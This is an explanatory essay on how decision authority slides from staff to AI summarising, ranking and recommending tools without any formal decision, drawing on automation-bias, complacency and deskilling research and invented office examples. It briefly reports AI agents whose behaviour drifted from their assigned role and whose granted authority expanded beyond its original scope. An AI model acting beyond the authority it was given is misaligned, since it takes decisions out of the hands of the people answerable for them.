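# How responsibility shifts from people to AI tools without a formal decision

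## What does it mean for responsibility to shift without a formal decision?

Many organisations use AI tools to help staff make decisions that the law or the organisation's own rules reserve for a person, such as whether to pay a claim, which patient to see first, or whom to investigate. Software that informs or advises the person whose job is to decide is called a decision-support tool. Over time, such a tool can come to determine the outcome while the person still signs off on it, sometimes without anyone in the organisation having decided that it should.

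In an invented but ordinary example, a city office that handles applications for housing support buys a tool to summarise case files, some of which run to two hundred pages. At first the caseworkers read the file and use the summary as an index. The summaries turn out to be good, so caseworkers begin to read them first and open the file only when something looks odd. A software update then adds a suggested outcome at the end of each summary, and the suggestion is usually right. Two years after the purchase, a caseworker with sixty applications waiting reads the suggestion, skims the rest of the summary and signs. The procedure manual has not changed and still requires the caseworker to examine the application and decide.

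### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Formal authority may come from a law, a job description or a written procedure, while real authority depends mostly on who has the information. In the paper's examples, none of which involve computers, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but will hold back when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing.

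The caseworker is in the same position as the superior in that account, with the right to refuse but little independent information for deciding when to use it. A summarising tool has no career to advance, so a theory about human subordinates fits it only loosely. The definitions still apply, because they depend on what determines the result. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies them to commercial language models, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, makes a similar point about control over which hypotheses and evidence reach the person who decides.

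Park adds that the vendor has already trained the model towards certain values, which few buyers of such a tool would think about. A customer can rewrite the instructions but cannot undo the training. Park put 20 two-option business scenarios to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The version of Meta's Llama with this training was much less able to change its recommendation than the version without it, even when the context gave good reason to. Some of the real authority that a caseworker loses may therefore pass to the vendor.

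According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, approval is meaningful only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. The caseworker is formally able to do all of this but, with sixty applications waiting, does none of it. Real authority has moved to the tool, even though the caseworker still holds formal authority. This is one form of what the organisational researcher Scott Snook called practical drift, the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure.

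### Responsibility, accountability and liability

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and they do not all shift together. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses: having the duties that come with a role, having caused an outcome, being legally liable for it, and being able to understand what the rules require and act accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies these senses to computers. Responsibility for a task, such as a caseworker's responsibility for examining applications, is the role sense.

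Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it.

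Liability is the legal determination of who caused a harm, intentionally or through negligence, and who pays for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues for separating liability from accountability, because liability concerns punishment and compensation while accountability covers what everyone involved did. There is little agreement on how to use these terms. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reviews several competing schemes and finds the relation between accountability and responsibility especially open to dispute.

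In the housing office, the tool now does most of the examining, but accountability has not moved with the work. An applicant who appeals will still want reasons from the caseworker or the city, and a court will look to the city for any damages. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) state in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that only people bear responsibility for consequences, and that only people decide how authority goes to machines. The first claim makes "responsibility shifts to the tool" a loose phrase, since what shifts is the task and the real authority over it. The second claim is true only of formal authority, because real authority can move without anyone deciding that it should.

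When responsibility shifts without a formal decision, a person still answers for a choice that somebody or something else has largely made. Some workplaces are set up this way from the outset. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of workers, AI systems in finance acted as arbiters. The systems made the consequential decisions, and staff had to explain those decisions to customers. In health care, by contrast, the systems were assistants, and clinicians kept both the final decision and the accountability for it. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes that are fully automated except for people who act as a rubber stamp.

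Hill (2026) points out in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that executives were approving commitments based on other people's analysis long before AI, often without examining it properly. In Hill's view, AI can change the volume and speed of such contributions, and how easy it is to produce explanations that look complete.

### The four stages of a decision

A decision has parts, and a tool can take over some of them and leave the rest to people, so "the tool decides" is too coarse a description. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of function that a machine can perform: collecting information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it.

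A car has an example of each. The reversing camera captures a view the driver cannot see. A traffic service analyses the movements of thousands of phones and estimates a twenty-minute delay. The navigation system chooses a route, and cruise control acts by working the throttle to hold the speed. The model is mainly useful for showing that the same car can be highly automated in one of these respects and entirely manual in another.

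Researchers usually rate how automated the choosing stage is on a ten-level scale that goes back to the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 10, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

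The tool the housing office bought automated much of the collecting and analysing but none of the choosing. The update raised choosing to level 4, or to level 5 if the signature itself releases the payment. The level has not changed since. Yet a caseworker who approves every proposal within seconds gets results much like those of level 6, where proposals go ahead unless somebody objects. The levels don't reflect this change in use because they describe how the software works.

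Part of the shift may be present from the first day a tool is used. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers often automate human decision-making by accident when they meant to support it. In most systems built around recommendations, the person starts from the system's output and reasons backwards to check whether it makes sense. A worker quoted in *From Tool to Agent* said, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point." Holmberg and colleagues' "often" is a judgement based on the design of such tools, not a count of workplaces. It is useful because it separates the immediate effects of a screen layout from the effects of habit over two years.

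Such scales have many critics. In 2012, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. It reasoned that a mission consists of functions that keep changing and often run at the same time, and that the split between person and computer can differ for each function at a given moment. Bradshaw and colleagues, who quote the task force with approval, add that it is not always clear which of two actions ranks as "higher".

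Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human control to full automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other. A surgical robot, for example, uses more automation to give the surgeon finer control. Shneiderman recounts that Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels of automation.

New scales keep appearing despite these objections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out five levels for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. It treats autonomy as a deliberate choice by the developer, separate from how capable the agent is. It is reasonable to ask developers to make that choice, but this approach would miss the housing office, where nobody chose how much autonomy the tool would have. Most of the objections are to giving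 a whole system one number, so they apply less to the four stages, although Shneiderman thinks the stages also imply that full automation is the goal.

### Where the subject stops

An organisation may hand decisions to software openly. Aghion and Tirole reserve the word "delegation" for a transfer of the formal right to decide, after which the superior can no longer overrule. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a mathematical policy for handing over authority by degrees. The organisation sets how much weight an AI recommendation receives against its existing processes and controls, adjusts that weight as the quality of the information changes, and keeps the rule simple enough for auditors to follow. Even if the policy is unwise, it is written down and somebody approved it, so people can challenge it. The same is true of a process that managers built from the start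 around a token human signature. Wagner's term "quasi-automation" refers to an arrangement like this, but one cannot tell from the arrangement alone whether managers designed it or it developed gradually. The law has separate tests for whether the person or the tool made the decision.

Statistical models can also lose accuracy as conditions change from those reflected in their data. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from web searches, did well at first and then failed. Shneiderman, drawing on an analysis by David Lazer and colleagues, attributes the failure to changes in search algorithms, user behaviour and social context that its programmers had not foreseen. In the housing office, by contrast, the tool may be as accurate as when it was bought, but people use it differently. Both changes can happen together, which is worse than either alone, because a tool that is losing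 accuracy does the most damage where people have stopped checking it.

With AI agents, a change in authority is harder to distinguish from a change in the tool itself, because an agent's behaviour can change with use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which sorts 695 incidents by type, still treats the two separately. In 56 incidents, the agent's behaviour had drifted from its role or from what the user currently wanted. In 44, the authority the user had granted had expanded beyond its original scope. The collection contains only failures, so these counts don't show how common either problem is among agents in general.

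Function creep usually means reusing data for a new purpose, as when police search travel-card records that a transport company kept for billing. In that everyday sense, the housing office is a different case, because it uses the same files for the same purpose as before and only the division of work between caseworker and tool has changed. But the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, defines function creep more broadly, as an imperceptibly transformative, and therefore contestable, change in a data-processing system's "proper activity". That definition is wide enough to include the housing office. An essay for the AI Now Institute goes further and argues that creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate.

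### Adaptation or lost judgement

The housing office may not have a problem. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior who knows little about a matter does better to accept an informed proposal than to risk picking something worse. Holmberg and colleagues worry about disengaged staff, but they accept that high automation with little human involvement can be acceptable and beneficial when the stakes are low or time is short. Human review can even do harm. Hill cites a synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI did no better, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. Those experiments used weaker systems than offices can buy today, which if anything strengthens the case for using a good tool without human review.

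By contrast, the overloaded superior whom Aghion and Tirole also describe has no time to learn about each matter, loses control without meaning to and approves many poor proposals. Park calls the handover hazardous even when it is efficient, because the objectives built into a system may differ from the organisation's and the system's behaviour is hard to monitor. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), an essay on how rulers lose power to those who draft their papers, emphasises the effort of checking. To verify a legal brief or a diagnosis, a person has to repeat the work the tool was meant to save, so busy people accept the draft and "the act of governing degrades into the act of signing". The argument is strongest where checking takes as long as doing the work. It applies less to a suggested route, which a driver can judge at a glance, than to a two-hundred-page file.

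Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone has checked how well the tool decides. Suppose the housing office had compared several hundred of the tool's proposals with careful decisions by experienced staff, found the tool better, and rewritten the manual. Caseworkers would work as they do now, and critics would have much less to object to, though an applicant with a legal right to a human decision might still object. But nobody made that comparison. If caseworkers accept 97 of every 100 proposals, the tool may be excellent, but the figure is equally consistent with nobody reading the files any more.

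## How does a tool that gathers information come to set priorities, recommend and act?

A tool that gathers information can come to control outcomes through four changes in how people use it. Staff start to read its summaries instead of the original documents. They then let its ranking determine which cases they examine. Next, they give the answer it recommends unless they have a reason not to. Finally, the tool carries out that answer unless somebody stops it. Each change requires only a small alteration to a screen or routine, which an office can make without revising the document that sets out who decides.

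A hypothetical insurance office receives 1,000 claims a month and has enough staff to examine 200 closely. It pays the other 800 after checking only that the form is complete and the policy is valid. The written delegation, which sets out who may decide what, gives every decision on a claim to a claims officer. At first, officers skim the covering page of each claim and pick the 200 that seem most in need of examination. The office then buys a tool that collects the documents for each claim in one place.

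### The summary selects what the officer sees

The supplier soon adds a half-page summary that appears when an officer opens a claim. The documents are one click away, but an officer short of time works only from the summary. If it omits a letter explaining why a claim arrived late, the officer may refuse the claim for lateness without knowing the letter exists.

A summary can have this effect even if every sentence in it is true. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model cut the management commentary in each of 300 quarterly reports by large US companies to about 4% of its length. Two other models then judged whether the full text and the summary supported a positive, neutral or negative view of the company. The judgement changed between the full text and the summary for 31.5% of the reports. It changed for 7.0% when the same models reread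 the full text, so inconsistency in the models explains only a small part of the changes.

The summaries tended to keep the main results and omit the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% in the summaries. Where a summary had changed the judgement, restoring the missing context brought back the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when the researchers added the same number of other facts. Instructing the model to preserve qualifications reduced the rate of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%. Different summarising models also shifted judgements in different directions, so an office's choice of supplier could unintentionally bias its decisions.

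All the judges in this experiment were AI models. A person might notice that something was missing and open the file, so the 31.5% is not an estimate for human readers. But people do not always go back to the source. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. One recruiter put AI summaries of job interviews in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. The full transcripts remained available, but the recruiter said "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them".

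Most of these recruiters felt in full control of hiring because they regarded the AI's work as low-level. One insisted that an interview tool made no decisions and was only a transcript, but also used it to pull out everything a candidate had said about pay. Summarising looks clerical, and managers have long given such work to assistants, so handing it to a tool does not seem to transfer authority. Nor does using a tool that lists evidence for and against each option without recommending one. But Holmberg and colleagues point out that the person who decides typically has no part in producing that evidence.

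### The ranking determines which claims get attention

Once the insurance office's tool holds information on all 1,000 claims, sorting them takes little extra work. The list, which used to be in order of arrival, is now sorted by a score that estimates how likely each claim is to contain a problem. Officers start at the top and run out of time after about 200, so nobody examines the other 800 closely.

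The office examines 200 claims, as it did before, but it now picks those with the highest scores instead of letting officers choose. The claims ranked 200th and 201st may differ by a fraction of a point, yet an officer will study only the 200th. A good ranking helps the same staff find more problems. But if it misses some type of problem, the office may not find out for a long time, because it looks closely only at the top-ranked claims.

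The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to identify cases for possible enforcement action. It described the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, in a dispute over what it had to disclose. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that IPIC saves staff from "searching for the next suitable action or record to consider" and returns results in order of priority. Managers can refine the list, and a caseworker always makes the final decision. The Home Office therefore denied that IPIC was an automated decision-making tool, and the commissioner accepted this.

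That description may be accurate, but it concerns what happens to a case after a caseworker takes it up, and a ranking also affects the cases that nobody takes up. A ranking can have this effect without advanced technology. The Home Office says that IPIC "is not trained", meaning that it applies rules written by staff rather than learned from data.

A tool that ranks cases can influence which ones get close attention without approving or rejecting any, so ranking does not look like a transfer of authority. Every office has to take its work in some order, and no one tells a claimant ranked 640th that the office has decided not to look closely at their claim. One recruiter in the study by Surati and colleagues called a screening tool "basically like a filter" and saw no need to double-check whom it removed, so the tool's assessment may have been the only one those candidates received.

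### The recommendation becomes the default

After its next update, the claims tool preselects a decision. Officers used to find the decision field empty and choose whether to pay, reduce or refuse the claim. Now they can accept the tool's choice by clicking "confirm", but they have to explain any change in a box that appears only when they select a different option.

The office has good reasons to want those explanations, which can help the supplier correct the tool and discourage officers from favouring particular claimants. But they also make disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it. If an explanation takes ten minutes, an officer who changes 40 recommendations a month spends five hours more on explanations than one who changes ten. An officer with a vague doubt will often let the recommendation stand, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output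 without looking for evidence against it.

The campaign group Privacy International found a similar imbalance in documents the Home Office released about IPIC. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain a rejected recommendation but not an accepted one. They also have more time to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse. The group complained to the ICO in August 2025. In a supporting statement it published, representatives of affected migrants said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

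According to the ICO, the Home Office says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts could be correct, because rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work when there are no targets. The documents describe the tool's design, so they cannot show how often the extra work changes what a caseworker does.

Colleagues can make people justify departing from an AI recommendation, just as a box on a screen can. The recruiting director who called the AI recommendation "the starting point" in *From Tool to Agent* had a team that usually followed it, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others. The director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The doctors in the study, by contrast, evaluated and overrode the system's output as a normal part of their job.

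The study is based on interviews with 16 US workers, six in health care, five in finance and five in management roles or in jobs where software directed the work. All had used their system for at least three months. Each arrangement appeared mainly in one sector, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the sector. They did not interview the people who had chosen the systems. The interviews show that a recommendation can become the default in professional work, but not how often this happens.

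A tool may gain authority even when nobody requires an explanation. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, draw on their earlier studies of advance care planning and peer support for mental health. In advance care planning, people record their wishes about treatment in case they later cannot decide for themselves. Participants who tried prototype AI agents for this were wary of any that seemed to "improve" their stated wishes, and asked whether such a system would make their own decision or the "right" one. In peer support, confident or prescriptive suggestions seemed to shift responsibility away from the supporter.

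Sim and Choo conclude that authority "often emerged through perception rather than mandate". Their short workshop paper is meant to provoke discussion, and it reports how people perceived the tools without measuring whether people's decisions changed. Still, it suggests why labeling a tool "advisory" in a procedure may not determine how much weight people give its advice.

A recommendation does not look like a transfer of authority, because the officer can still reject it and still signs the decision. To the officer, the only change may be that the form now arrives filled in instead of blank.

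### What it means if people change 1% of outcomes

Suppose officers in the invented office change 10 of the 200 recommendations they review each month. The other 190 go out as recommended, and the 800 lowest-ranked claims go through on the routine check. People therefore change 10 of 1,000 outcomes, or 1%, while the written delegation still assigns every decision to a claims officer. A manager who counts only the reviewed claims will report that officers change 5%.

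Neither figure proves that anything is wrong, because the tool may be right. The office would record 10 changes if the tool made 10 mistakes among the 200 claims and officers corrected them all. It would also record 10 if the tool made 40 mistakes and officers corrected only 10, signing 30 wrong decisions. Some of the 190 agreements may also come from officers who worked through the claim themselves and reached the same answer.

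The figures show even less about the 800 claims that get only a routine check. If 16 of them deserved a different outcome, the records would not show it, because no officer reviewed them closely. This was also true of the 800 claims that got a routine check before the office bought the tool, but officers had at least skimmed each covering page and decided which claims to leave alone. The tool's real authority over the 200 depends on how carefully officers review its recommendations, but it also decides which claims get a close review at all, and nobody checks that decision.

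### The action goes ahead unless someone stops it

Claims now pile up waiting for an officer to click "confirm", and customers complain about the delay. The office sets the system to issue the recommended decision after 48 hours unless an officer stops it. A claim that nobody has looked at, perhaps because an officer is off sick for a week, now gets a decision instead of waiting in a backlog.

The time limit moves the system from level 5 (approval) to level 6 (veto) on the ten-level scale of automation, so if an officer does nothing, a decision now takes effect instead of waiting for approval. Managers see the limit as a setting that helps the office meet its deadlines, and it does not look like a transfer of authority because officers can still stop any decision.

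An organisation can put a separate step between accepting a recommendation and acting on it. According to the Home Office, accepting an IPIC recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in another system. This gives them a chance to reconsider, although they may just copy across the recommendation they have already accepted.

A second Home Office tool, which helps review the GPS tags worn by some migrants on immigration bail, may do more than recommend. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* alleges that the tool calculates a "harm score" that automatically sets the minimum period a person must wear an ankle tag. Reviewers can accept or reject the tool's recommendation on whether the tag should stay on, but the group says human involvement in the score appears inadequate.

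People may feel in control even when they let a tool's choices take effect with little review. In the study by Surati and colleagues, one recruiter used an AI agent that screened applicants and approved about 15% of them. The recruiter could "almost blindly" move that group on to interviews but still felt in control, explaining that "I am still the responsible one" and that the agent did only what it was told. The recruiter would still answer for the result, but the agent had made most of the choice.

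### Do the changes happen in this order?

The order is a useful guide to what might change next in an office, but tools don't always follow it. Neither *From Tool to Agent* nor *Resume-ing Control* tracked a tool over time, so neither can show a workplace going through all four changes. Their interviews and several other cases include tools that started at a late stage, skipped stages or moved back to an earlier one.

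In some workplaces, the tool made decisions from the start, as the loan systems in *From Tool to Agent* did, so no gradual change is needed to explain its role. The organisations in the five management cases had also adopted their systems officially, and at one chain someone visited weekly to check that staff were following the software. Even so, the researchers found that workers' roles often emerged only after the systems were in place. An organisation can formally adopt a tool without deciding how much control its staff will keep.

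A tool can also shape decisions before it has any cases to summarise. Recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and the rubrics for scoring candidates. One team scored candidates with an AI-written rubric that nobody had reviewed. The rubric included an item that should not have been there, and the resulting rankings were inappropriate. Criteria like these influence every later step, even if people do all the ranking and recommending.

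People may use the same tool in several ways within one project. *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support* (2026) describes groups of graduate students who used AI to review research literature. Sometimes they asked it to criticise decisions they had already drafted, and sometimes it produced the research questions, search terms or criteria for including a study. The course plan divided the work into separate phases, but in practice it was sometimes unclear whether the students or the tool decided the method.

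Large organisations can introduce tools at several stages of a process at once. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists systems that the UK immigration authorities are testing or using. Some summarise asylum interviews, a tool called IPIC prioritises cases, and another marks possible sham marriages with a red or green light. A tool could therefore rank a person's case or make a recommendation about it without its role ever having expanded.

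Responsibility can also move back from the tool to people. A crew member in *From Tool to Agent* said that staff follow the scheduling system for a while after each inspection and then "go back to what we want". One recruiter still ran manual searches because these found better candidates than the AI did. According to Privacy International, the Home Office withdrew an algorithm for sorting visa applications in 2020 when threatened with legal action over discrimination between nationalities.

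Taking control back does not always improve decisions. Some recruiters stopped trusting applications that candidates had polished with AI, and relied more on gut instinct and "vibe checks". Surati and colleagues warn that this may bring back the bias that many of the recruiters had hoped AI would reduce.

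## Why do people stop checking?

People stop checking a tool mainly because checking takes time and rarely finds a mistake. An insurance officer who has found no fault with the tool's recommendations on 50 claims has evidence that the tool is usually reliable, and will probably read the next claim less carefully. A heavy workload makes this more likely. After a year or two of confirming recommendations, the officer may also have become worse at assessing claims, and so less able to notice a mistake.

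### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied these problems in pilots and control-room operators long before offices had AI. They call it complacency when people monitor a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of omission by paying a fraudulent claim because the tool did not flag it, and an error of commission by refusing a valid claim because the tool recommended refusal.

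*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh shows how much having other tasks affects people's checking. Volunteers in a flight simulation kept a target centred and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They were also supposed to notice when that system failed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had been equally reliable throughout were much worse at this than people whose system had varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the system's reliability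 varied.

People with too much to do have to neglect something, and it is often sensible to neglect checking a machine that seldom fails. But organisations often buy a tool so that staff can handle more work, which creates the conditions in which people become complacent.

### Why a better tool may get less scrutiny

As a tool improves, each mistake takes more work to find. Suppose a careful check of one claim takes 15 minutes, so checking 200 takes 50 hours. If the tool gets 20 of them wrong, the officers spend two and a half hours for each mistake they find. If it gets two wrong, they spend 25 hours.

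Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a mathematical model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI gets better. To test it, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some recruiters better AI than others. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that the recruiters had to judge each applicant's mathematical ability. The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew their real scores.

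Recruiters with a better AI made worse judgements than those with a weaker one, according to an account in Big Think. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations blindly and did not improve with experience. Those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and got better at using it. In a book passage that Collins quotes, the business professor Ethan Mollick adds that the recruiters with the better AI also did worse than those with no AI.

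A better tool can lead to worse results if people check it less carefully. If a tool gets 20 of 200 claims wrong and officers catch 16 of the mistakes, the office issues four wrong decisions. If a better tool gets eight wrong, but officers have relaxed and catch only two, it issues six. A tool that got only two wrong would lead to fewer wrong decisions than either, even if nobody checked its work. The danger is greatest with tools that are good enough for people to relax but still make mistakes that matter, and an office cannot tell whether it has such a tool without measuring how often the tool is wrong.

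People who choose to consult an AI may be more likely to accept its answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who could decide whether to ask for advice copied it word for word twice as often as those who were given it without asking. Each participant got advice on only two tasks, so the experiments cannot show how this behaviour develops with use.

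Even people who keep looking will miss a larger share of mistakes as mistakes become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images, similar to baggage scans, for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Mistakes in AI-written text may be even harder to spot because the text around them reads well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

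### What happens when the tool starts to choose

How closely people stay involved also depends on which part of the decision the tool takes over. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and scored how closely this order matched the order of people's performance. The scores ranged from −1, if performance consistently got worse with more automation, to +1, if it consistently improved.

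While the automation worked, more of it went with better performance (an average score of +0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34). People also tended to know less about what was going on when more of the task was automated (−0.29). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

The pattern was stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. The score was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for taking over after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues argue that this is because choosing an action yourself helps you keep track of the situation. In the insurance office, the tool began choosing what to do when an update made it fill in the decision field. Until then, an officer had to form some view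 of a claim to finish it.

The −0.90 is less solid than it looks because, based on the results for each experiment, it appears to come from only two of the six. The scores also measure how consistent an effect was across conditions, not how large it was. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and taking over from a broken machine is different from noticing that a working one has given a wrong answer.

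Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow automation researcher David Kaber, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. The finding is still a good reason to watch closely what staff do after a tool starts recommending decisions, but managers can't use it to predict how much worse staff's checking will get.

### Losing the skill that checking needs

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

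Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge of the work. These users lose practice, and people who learn a job with the agent may never acquire the skill. Watching passively also makes them understand less of what the agent is doing. Developers may then worsen the problem by training systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, the training rewards that style, and the next version becomes harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a potential feedback loop and have not measured one in operation.

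The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on their screens. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the procedure determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

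Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided procedures, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in practice.

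The study did not follow any centres that went without AI, so other changes that winter could also explain the drop. One large change came in January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload might have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

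The patients differed too, but Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed.

Detection was also fairly low when the AI was on. The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, compared with 28.4% without AI before its introduction. The difference could be chance. But a heavier schedule or a change in patients would lower detection both with and without the AI, while lost skill should matter less when the AI is helping. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, from the same figures, that trials comparing doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because using the AI has made the doctors worse at working without it.

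In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have reallocated their skill. When a tool reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist might spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters, calling their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asking for rigorous trials.

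A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

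The trial might have missed a small decline, since some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. It also counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory. But the results may differ because of when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably got used to waiting for a prompt, and their underlying ability was intact. The loss could still affect office workers who check a tool's work, because they are still using the tool.

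Other evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues report that a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which would have masked a loss.

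Less is known about people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but they studied only six endoscopists. A meta-analysis of five randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that AI helps trainees and less-experienced doctors while it is switched on. It names the effect on their later unaided work as the priority for research.

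Mitchell and colleagues' argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent prompts the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This is a fair reply for agents, whose users often approve requests without paying much attention. It is less convincing for a tool that summarises claims, since a summary is also a document for the user to judge.

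### Does checking decline over weeks and months?

Responsibility can take a long time to shift from people to tools, but many experiments on automation end within hours. Some experiments with AI run longer, but few appear to measure whether people check its work.

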